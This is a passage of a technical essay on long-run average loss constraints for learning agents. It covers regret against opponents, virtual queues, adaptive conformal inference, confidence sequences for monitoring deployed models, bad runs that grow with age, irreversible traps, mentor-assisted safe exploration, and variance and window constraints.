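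A long-run constraint lets the agent drive fast on ice for a while in the hope that the ice will end, so the opponent bases the length of each icy stretch on how the agent drives. It keeps the road icy as long as the agent has driven fast on more than 3/4 of all turns so far. If the ice never ended, the agent would have to bring that share down to 1/2 to meet the constraint, so the share must eventually fall to 3/4. The opponent then makes the road dry for as many turns as the icy stretch lasted, and starts again. At the end of each dry stretch, half of all turns have been icy, so driving fast throughout would have earned 1 per turn without exceeding the ceiling. The agent has driven fast on at most 7/8 of its turns and earned at most 7/8 per turn. Its average reward is therefore at least 1/8 too low infinitely often.

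Mannor and colleagues also worked out what reward the agent *can* achieve. It is given by the highest convex function of the share of icy turns that never exceeds the best reward in hindsight. In the example, this function is the straight line from 1 (no ice) to 0 (only ice).

| Share of icy turns | Best reward in hindsight | Reward the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
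| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a single constraint, the agent cannot achieve any continuous function of the icy share that is higher than this one at any point. One way to achieve this function is to use *calibrated* forecasts, meaning that when the agent forecasts a 70 percent chance of ice, about 70 percent of those turns are icy, and likewise for other forecasts. The agent follows the best mix that would keep the constraint if the forecast were right. The constraint then holds on average within each group of turns with similar forecasts, and so overall.

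The difficulty disappears if only the agent or only the world affects the loss. For example, if the constraint were on fuel and driving fast used the same amount on any road, the agent could match the best choice in hindsight.

Later researchers kept the goal but weakened the competitor. According to *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025), the fastest known algorithms have regret and violation that both grow roughly like √T. The regret is measured against fixed mixes that satisfy the constraints in expectation, which is stricter than satisfying them on average over the whole history. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a competitor that must stay within its budget over windows of K turns. A driver who is always fast would exceed that budget during a long icy stretch, so the comparison excludes him.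 The agent's own constraint still has no window, but judging its performance requires choosing K.

### Keeping a running debt

If the agent has a safe action, it can keep a constraint by tracking a single number, which engineers call a **virtual queue**. The agent adds each loss to this number and subtracts c, never letting it go below 0. The same counter checks a token-bucket bound, but here the agent uses it to choose its actions.

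Each turn raises the debt by at least the loss minus c. Over n turns, the total loss is therefore at most cn plus the final debt, so the average loss is at most c + debt/n. If the debt never exceeds K, the average loss can exceed c by at most K/n. In the icy road example, the agent could drive slowly whenever its debt is 10 or more. The debt then stays below 10.5, and the total loss never exceeds 0.5n + 10.5, whatever the weather.

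Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, applied the same idea to forecasts. A forecaster gives a range each day, and the true value should fall outside it on a share α of days, say 10 percent. In the simplest version of their method, the range is a point forecast plus or minus a radius q. After each day, the forecaster changes the radius by

q(next) = q + η(e − α),

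where e is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and η is a fixed step. With η = 0.5 degrees, a miss widens the radius by 0.45 degrees and a hit narrows it by 0.05.

If we add up these changes over T days, everything cancels except the first and last radius:

average error rate − α = (final radius − first radius)/(ηT).

So the error rate must approach α if the radius stays within bounds, and the forecaster can keep it there. Suppose the point forecast is never more than 20 degrees off. A range with a radius above 20 can't miss, so the radius shrinks. A negative radius gives an empty range, which always misses, so the radius grows. The radius therefore stays between −0.05 and 20.45, and the number of misses always stays within 41 of 10 percent of the number of days. The error rate is then within 4.1 percentage points of 10 percent after 1,000 days, and within 0.41 points after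 10,000. The derivation uses no probabilities, so it also holds if the weather follows the growing runs, the doubling runs or an opponent's plan.

Gibbs and Candès's original version adjusts a target percentile instead of the radius. With the step they used, 0.005, the number of errors could be off by up to 181, so the guarantee is weak over the first 500 days. In practice the method did much better. They forecast the volatility of 12 stocks and measured errors over windows of 500 trading days. They showed results for four of the stocks, chosen because an ordinary method clearly failed on them. On those four, the adaptive method's error rate varied around 10 percent by about as much as chance alone would produce. One was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for which the ordinary method failed during the 2008 financial crisis.

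The same cancellation works for problems other than forecasting ranges. In *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) consider any agent that corrects a set of parameters by a fixed step times an error signal (the gradient of some loss). They say the agent reaches **gradient equilibrium** when the average signal goes to 0, and show that this happens exactly when the parameters grow more slowly than time. For example, a hospital can correct its predictions of how long patients will stay by adding a fixed fraction of each error to a running correction. The predictions then become right on average, and they do so within each group of patients if each group has its own correction.

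With one parameter, the average signal shrinks at a rate of 1/T if every signal pushes the parameter back once it is far from 0. With several parameters, the signals can push at right angles to the line from 0 to the parameters' position, so the parameters spiral outwards. The average signal is then only guaranteed to shrink at a rate of 1/√T, the same as in Blackwell's guarantee.

### Right on average, useless every day

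A forecaster can be wrong on exactly 10 percent of days without using any weather data, by giving an infinitely wide range on nine days in every ten and an empty range on the tenth. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes this "Trivial Predictor" among its baselines to test measures of coverage (the share of true values that fall within their ranges). The predictor's error rate is also 10 percent over short stretches, since any block of 100 days contains exactly ten empty ranges.

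One remedy is to penalize bad radii directly. For a 10 percent error rate, the *pinball loss* is 0.9 per degree when the radius is too small and 0.1 per degree when it is too large. Suppose the point forecast is always off by 2 degrees. A forecaster that alternates between nine days with a radius of 20 and one day with a radius of 0 has an average pinball loss of 1.8, while a constant radius of 2 has a loss of zero. Low regret against the best constant radius therefore rules out this trick, as *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out.

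But low regret isn't enough by itself. In the same world, a forecaster could use a radius of 2 − 1/t on day t, which gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.67 and so on. Its regret per day goes to 0, yet it misses every time. Angelopoulos and colleagues give similar examples and show that neither property implies the other, even for smooth losses. A forecaster therefore needs both guarantees. The update rule above provides them if η is about 20/√T, but the forecaster then has to know T.

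Even both together don't guarantee that ranges are narrow on average. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (Principato and Stoltz, 2025) treats errors and average width as two payoffs in a Blackwell game. It cites a proof that no useful limit on width is possible against an unrestricted opponent. The paper's strategy keeps the error rate right for every sequence. Its guarantee on width improves the more restricted the opponent's behaviour turns out to be, and the forecaster doesn't need to know this in advance.

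Keeping the average too close to its target also has a drawback, which *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) measures. Suppose the world is stable and an ideal forecaster has exactly a 10 percent chance of a miss each day, independently of the past. Its number of misses after T days still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.3√T, or 30 after 10,000 days. After about 19,000 days, the number will often be more than 41 away from the target by chance alone. A forecaster that must stay within 41 misses of the target has to compensate by deliberately making its ranges too wide or too narrow.

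Gui and colleagues require the average error rate over T days to stay within κT^(−β) of its target for some constant κ, so a larger β is stricter. They count the days on which either a forecaster that meets this requirement or an ideal one misses, but not both. In the worst case over stable worlds, this count must grow at least like √T when β is at most 1/2, and like T^β when β is larger. Any forecaster that has to learn about its world differs from the ideal one on about √T days anyway, so constraints up to β = 1/2 don't make the count grow faster. At β = 1, the total number of errors may deviate from its target only by a constant, and the forecaster has to differ from the ideal one on a fixed share of all days.

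A simple method reaches these limits by using the radius that would have covered 90 percent of past days and overriding it only when it would put the constraint at risk. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps does worse, with the number of differing days growing as T^((1+β)/2). For β = 1/2 and 10,000 days, that is about 1,000 differing days instead of 100, ignoring constants. So an agent that wants to do well in a stable world should let its total deviate by a multiple of √n rather than by a constant.

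### A guarantee for every interval

A good average since the first turn can hide a long bad stretch. Bhatnagar and colleagues give the example of a point forecast that is off by 1 for the first half of the time and by 100 for the second. Low regret over the whole period is little evidence of how well a method did in either half.

*Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) introduced **strongly adaptive** methods, which bound the regret on every interval at once. In the version of Bhatnagar and colleagues, a new learner starts on every turn and runs for as many turns as the largest power of 2 that divides the turn's number. The learner that starts at turn 7 runs for one turn, the one from turn 12 for four and the one from turn 16 for 16. Only about log₂ t learners are running at turn t. A master algorithm takes a weighted average of their answers, giving more weight to learners that have done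 better than the average since they started.

Turns 5 to 22 show why this covers every interval. The learner that starts at turn 5 covers that turn, the one that starts at turn 6 covers turns 6 and 7, the one that starts at turn 8 covers turns 8 to 15, and the one that starts at turn 16 covers the rest. A learner's regret grows like the square root of the time it has been active. Since each stretch is at least twice as long as the one before, except possibly the last, the square roots add up to at most a fixed multiple of the square root of the whole interval's length.

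For every interval of k turns in a history of T turns, the regret in pinball loss is at most

15D√(k(log T + 1)),

where D is the largest possible error of the point forecast. *Online Learning* (2019) explains why the bound has to depend on k. A bound of √T for all intervals would be meaningless for any interval shorter than √T.

The constant makes this guarantee weak on short intervals. For T = 10,000, the bound is below the largest possible pinball loss only for intervals longer than about 2,800 turns. The experiments were more encouraging. On 4,227 daily time series with a target error rate of 10 percent, Bhatnagar and colleagues measured how far the error rate was from the target in the worst 20-turn block of each series. With one of their forecasting models, this gap averaged 47 percentage points for the standard method and 21 for theirs, which also gave narrower ranges.

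These guarantees bound regret, so they compare the agent with the best constant choice on each interval. If every choice is bad for a thousand turns, the agent may do badly too. To guarantee the right error rate on every interval, Bhatnagar and colleagues had to assume that the distribution of forecast errors is fairly regular and changes slowly.

Lee and colleagues removed that assumption by proving that gradient equilibrium and approachability are equivalent, so an algorithm for either problem can solve the other with the same error rate, up to a constant. Earlier work, including *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010), had already connected approachability with regret. Lee and colleagues could therefore convert strongly adaptive algorithms into ones whose average error signal is small on every interval.

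However, the conversion can bring back the useless forecasts. In one version, the agent uses only the direction that the algorithm recommends and multiplies it by a number that grows with time, such as t. For a single radius, the agent then chooses either t or −t. After a while, every range is either empty or wide enough to include anything.

Some problems allow no strongly adaptive method. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) proves that, with a restricted form of feedback, no algorithm can guarantee that regret on every interval grows only as some fixed power, less than one, of the interval's length. An algorithm that explores often enough to do well on short intervals loses too much over the whole period.

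### Checking the average as it grows

An observer who sees every loss can calculate the running average exactly. She needs statistics to tell whether a high average is bad luck or whether the expected losses behind it are too high. If she computes an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval after every turn, she will eventually be misled. Even for a fair coin, the probability is 1 that at least one of these intervals will exclude the true value of 1/2.

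A **confidence sequence** is a series of intervals, one per turn, with a probability of at least 95 percent that *all* of them contain the true value. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that this is equivalent to being valid at any stopping time. The observer can therefore look after every turn and stop whenever she likes, for any reason.

When the world changes, the true value can be the average so far of each turn's expected loss, given everything that happened before it. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) constructs sequences for this moving target. We can derive a simple one-sided version from Hoeffding's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, with a probability of at least 95 percent, the total loss never exceeds the total expected loss by more than

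61 + 0.0061n

at any turn n. The proof again uses a gambler who starts with one unit of money and has no favourable bets. She has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units, but by betting on high losses she would get there if the total crossed this line.

After 1,000 turns, the margin is 0.067 per turn. After 10,000 it is 0.012, so a running average of 0.52 is good evidence that the average expected loss has been above 0.5. This line still works best at one time scale, around turn 10,000, and its margin never falls below 0.006. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives confidence sequences without this limitation, whose width shrinks roughly like 1/√t.

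Several monitoring systems for deployed models rely on such methods. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) applies them to a model's average risk after deployment. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends this to models that keep adapting, and raises an alarm when a lower bound on the current risk exceeds what the original risk would justify. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors credit-risk models by combining each month's evidence using a method that stays valid however often someone checks the result.

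A confidence sequence gives no guarantee about later turns unless the observer also assumes that the future will resemble the past. In the world of doubling runs, every low point of the running average comes just before a bad run longer than the whole history. An alarm based on the running average can also come long after a change. If the average loss is 0.1 over a million turns and every turn after that is bad, the average takes another 800,000 turns to reach 0.5.

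## What harm does a long-run average still allow?

An agent that has learned to keep its running average loss at or below 0.01 on every turn can still have all its bad turns in a row, and the longer it has lived, the longer that streak can be. If the limit applies only to the *expected* average, the agent may also accept a small chance of permanent ruin.

### Bad runs that grow with age

After 99n good turns, n bad turns in a row bring the running average to 0.01. So the agent can have 100 bad turns in a row after 9,900 good ones, or 10,000 after 990,000, without the average exceeding 0.01. If a turn lasts one minute, the second case allows a week of continuous failure after nearly two years of good service. For a hospital's power supply, that week would be far worse than the same 10,000 minutes of failure spread evenly over the two years, because a battery can cover a one-minute outage.

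The agent can do this repeatedly. If it is at the ceiling and then has only good turns until its age doubles, it can have another bad run about 1 percent as long as the good stretch. A bound of the form cn + K allows K/0.99 more bad turns than this, but the agent can use those extra turns only once.

A long-run average of exactly 0 still allows bad runs of any length. Suppose the kth bad run starts at turn k³ and lasts k turns. The runs keep getting longer, but they are far enough apart that the running average goes to 0. For example, the hundredth run starts at turn one million and lasts 100 turns, and by its end the running average is only about 0.005.

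A ceiling on the discounted average computed from the first turn is even weaker. For γ = 0.999, all the turns from turn 4,603 onwards carry 1 percent of the total weight, so an agent with no earlier losses could fail on every one of them and have a discounted average loss of only 0.01.

### A small chance of permanent ruin

Suppose the agent takes a gamble like that of the robot with the coin, but with better odds. Its loss is 0 forever with probability 0.99 and 1 forever with probability 0.01. This gamble meets a ceiling of 0.01 on expected average loss, but it violates the same ceiling if every history must meet it.

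The appropriate version depends partly on how many agents there are. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives* (2011) recommends using expectations when the combined behaviour of many copies of a system matters, and probabilities of individual histories when one particular run matters. A company with 10,000 delivery robots might accept losing 100 of them, but a town below a single dam can't spread its risk this way.

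A ceiling on discounted loss can allow a policy that the same ceiling on long-run average loss would forbid. The delivery robot that Baumann and colleagues describe has a 1 percent chance of destruction on each trip through the crowd. If we count a loss of 1 for the trip on which it is destroyed and for every later trip it misses, always taking the direct route gives an expected long-run average loss of 1, so any lower ceiling forbids that policy. With a discount factor of 0.5 per trip, the expected discounted loss is only 0.0198. That meets a ceiling of 0.02, although the robot has a 99.3 percent chance of destruction within 500 trips.

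All of this assumes that the loss includes ruin. If the loss counts only bumps and scrapes, a destroyed robot incurs none, so it meets the constraint trivially, like the forecaster who gives infinitely wide ranges.

### Steps that an agent can't test

A ceiling on every history keeps an agent out of traps only if the agent knows where they are. It can't safely find out by trial, because the trial itself may be irreversible. As Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remark in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

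An agent that insists on learning everything is especially at risk. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents whose expected future loss is certain to approach the lowest achievable from their current position, in any environment with computable probabilities. Such an agent can never stop exploring. However often an action has turned out badly, some computable environment fits everything the agent has seen but makes the action turn out well next time, and the agent must do well in that environment too.

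They assume that no strategy keeps losses near 0 forever in the true environment, since an agent that found one could stop looking for a better one. Under that assumption, they prove that, with probability 1, every event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to bring about its destruction by any means. They call an agent in the second state "incapacitated" because a capable agent in the real world would normally have the means.

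A low average risk can also add up to near-certain catastrophe. Suppose the risk of catastrophe on turn t is 1/(t+1). Over the first 999 turns, the average risk per turn is about 0.0065, and it goes to 0 as time passes. But the chance of surviving all 999 turns is 1/2 × 2/3 × ... × 999/1000, which is 1 in 1,000. For this reason, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, judge an agent by the product of its chances of survival on each turn. They require its total regret to go to 0, while the usual standard only requires its regret per turn to do so.

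### Keeping a way back

An early proposal was to explore only states from which the agent can return. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) compares this to a novice learning to fly a model helicopter, who at first keeps it low enough to land safely if the engine stops.

In their definition, someone recalls the agent at a random time, with probability 1−γ on each turn. A policy is **δ-safe** if the agent then gets back to its starting state with probability at least δ. They don't demand certainty, because extraordinarily bad luck can break almost any physical system. With δ = 0.99, the definition allows a 1 percent chance of ruin, just as the ceiling on expected loss does. The choice of γ also sets a time scale.

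Simpler definitions of safety have counterexamples. A list of forbidden moves isn't enough, because the same move can belong to a safe policy that uses it once and to an unsafe policy that repeats it until disaster is certain. Knowing that a way back exists isn't enough either. Suppose the way back is up on one map and left on another, and the agent thinks each map is equally likely to be right. It could return if it knew which map was right, but it has no single plan that it can rely on.

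Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They average the transition probabilities over everything the agent considers possible and subtract a penalty where those possibilities differ. The agent first plans its return and then explores as much as that plan permits. The agent may miss some safe exploration, but the method worked on grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

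Being able to return isn't enough on its own. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulated a rover on a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars with a crater. A version that checked only whether each place was safe soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. The full method also checked that the rover could return, and it explored over 80 percent of the area that the rover could safely reach.

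### Asking someone who knows

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent that learns about traps from an advisor. The advisor never enters a trap and has at least some small probability of choosing a best action. The agent picks a plausible hypothesis and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it; otherwise, the agent lets the advisor act and learns from the result.

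The regret shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4), and the number of times the agent has to ask grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4). For γ = 0.9999, ignoring constants, the regret is 0.1 and the agent asks 10 times. The agent has to know γ in advance, and the proof covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is similar. Their agent leaves exploration to a mentor, defers to the mentor less and less often, and eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

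Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that in general an agent that can ask a mentor for help either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But the agent can become self-sufficient if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that would be learnable if catastrophes were impossible, and if advice about one situation carries over to similar ones.

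The 2025 paper extends this to earning reward in worlds with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can never leave. Total regret against the mentor and the number of requests both grow more slowly than time. But if describing a situation takes n numbers, the bound on total regret after T turns grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With n = 10 and a million turns, the bound on regret per turn has fallen only to about half its starting value, again ignoring constants. The paper proves that such learning is possible, but its bound is far from a practical guarantee.

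### Does a limit on variance help?

One way to make good and bad turns less uneven is to limit the variance as well as the average. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013), in *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish three kinds:

- **Global variance** measures how much the long-run average differs between histories.
- **Local variance** measures how much single turns differ from the long-run average of their own history.
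- **Hybrid variance** measures how much single turns differ from the expected long-run average, and is small only if the other two are.

A limit on global variance restricts the gamble with permanent ruin. A 1 percent chance of ruin gives a global variance of 0.0099, so a limit of 0.001 would reduce the acceptable chance to about 0.1 percent.

Local variance detects some kinds of instability. A video stream that delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between has the same average as one that delivers 2 megabits every second, but its local variance is 8 rather than 0. Local variance doesn't detect long bad runs, because it ignores the order of the turns. If every loss is 0 or 1 and the average settles at 0.01, the local variance is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, whether the bad turns come one at a time or in ever longer runs.

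A variance limit can even cause ever longer runs. *Stability in Graphs and Games* (Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues, 2016) describes a system with two modes. The reward alternates between 0 and 4 in one mode and is always 1 in the other. Each round trip between the modes includes a turn with a reward of −10. The system must have an average reward of at least 1.5 and a local variance of at most 2.25.

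Spending half the time in each mode meets both limits exactly, but only if the system, like the robot at the dock, keeps lengthening its stays. No policy with finite memory can do this. The system also earns less than the average reward of 2 it could get by staying in the first mode.

Such limits are harder to compute with than a plain ceiling on average loss. The 2013 paper gives polynomial-time methods for a variance of exactly zero. For other limits, it shows that the exact problem is in NP for local and hybrid variance and in PSPACE for global variance, and that the best policies may need both memory and randomness.

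### Limits on every window

One way to rule out long bad runs is to return to windows, as Chatterjee and colleagues did when they strengthened the long-run average. The 2016 paper by Brázdil and colleagues defines **window stability** with a window length W and a checkpoint every D turns. The average over the W turns that start at each checkpoint must lie between two bounds. The windows do not overlap when D = W, like France's half-years, and a new window starts at every turn when D = 1.

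Their algorithm works out which moves are still permissible after each history, and the agent can then pursue any other goal using only those moves. The memory the agent needs depends mainly on how many checkpoints fall within a window, because it must keep a separate total for each. For losses of 0 or 1 and W = 100, their construction uses up to 10,000 memory states if D = 100, a million if D = 50, and 10^202 if D = 1.

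A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle entirely. When D = 1, neighbouring windows differ only in one turn at each end. If the bounds are tight, the loss on each turn has to match the loss W turns earlier, so the agent must keep repeating its earlier choices. Brázdil and colleagues used this to turn hard logical puzzles into window constraints, and proved that the problem is NP-hard for an agent on its own and PSPACE-hard against an opponent, even when all the numbers are small.

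Another option is to require only that most windows be acceptable. Klaška, Kučera and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Local Satisfaction of Long-Run Average Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, consider a machine that should run 90 percent of the time and be in maintenance for the rest. Ideally, every ten turns would include exactly one maintenance turn. A policy without memory achieves this in at most 43 percent of ten-turn stretches, although its long-run average is exactly right. A policy that counts nine running turns before each maintenance turn always achieves it, and one with less memory achieves it in about 74 percent of stretches.

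Finding the best policy is NP-hard here too, even when nothing happens by chance. Klaška and colleagues' practical method instead searches for policies that have the right long-run average, return to each kind of state at regular intervals, and randomize little.

### A floor for the worst case

Another approach combines a guarantee for every history with a good expected result. In *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013) give the example of a commuter who must reach work within 60 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average but can take more than an hour. Cycling always takes 45. The best plan is to try the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This takes about 37.45 minutes on average and never more than 58, so the guarantee adds less than five minutes to the average time for driving.

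The same idea applies to long-run averages. The agent must avoid settling in any part of the world where it can't guarantee the minimum, however good the expected average there, and even if a bad outcome has probability 0. Deciding whether a suitable finite-memory policy exists is in the same complexity class as the worst-case problem alone. But the policy may need a lot of memory, although either requirement alone can be met without any.

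The commuter's guarantee limits each trip. A guarantee on the long-run average rules out the gamble that risks permanent ruin, but it still allows bad runs that get longer as time goes on.

### Rules for every moment

The strictest option is a limit on every turn, which some constraints in Wachi and colleagues' survey impose. To obey such a limit while it learns, an agent must already know a good deal. According to the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues, most earlier methods that account for possible catastrophes assume either that the agent knows exactly which actions are catastrophic, or that it knows a fully safe policy and someone periodically resets it to its starting state. Their agent required neither assumption, but it does need the mentor.

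A limit on the *risk* at each turn is easier to meet but doesn't prevent ruin. If each turn may carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 100 turns is 63 percent. To keep the risk over its whole life to at most 1 percent, an agent could accept a risk of 0.01/(t(t+1)) on turn t, since these risks add up to 0.01. This is a bound of the form cn + K with c = 0, so the agent has a fixed allowance for its whole life that good behaviour never increases.

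### When an average is the better rule

In many worlds, the stricter rules are impossible to keep. A machine that needs maintenance on one turn in ten can't be available on every turn, but it can be available 90 percent of the time. In a world of fair coin tosses, every window constraint with a ceiling below 1 eventually fails, while the running average settles at 1/2. The bird that doesn't know which lever is best can't avoid trying bad ones. A rule against any avoidable loss would stop it from learning, but an average lets it make up for those losses later.

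Averages are also easier to work with. For a known MDP, a linear programme can find the best share of time to spend on each action in each state under a ceiling on long-run average loss, whereas exact window stability is NP-hard even for a single agent.

A long-run average is therefore a reasonable limit on losses from which the agent can recover, provided that something else protects it from irreversible ones. Many systems can recover from a short bad run but not from a long one. Limiting the length of bad runs means choosing a time scale again, but knowledge of the system sometimes provides one. If the hospital's battery lasts an hour, a rule against power cuts longer than an hour isn't arbitrary, whereas the agent that knows only about the stove has no comparable fact on which to base a limit.
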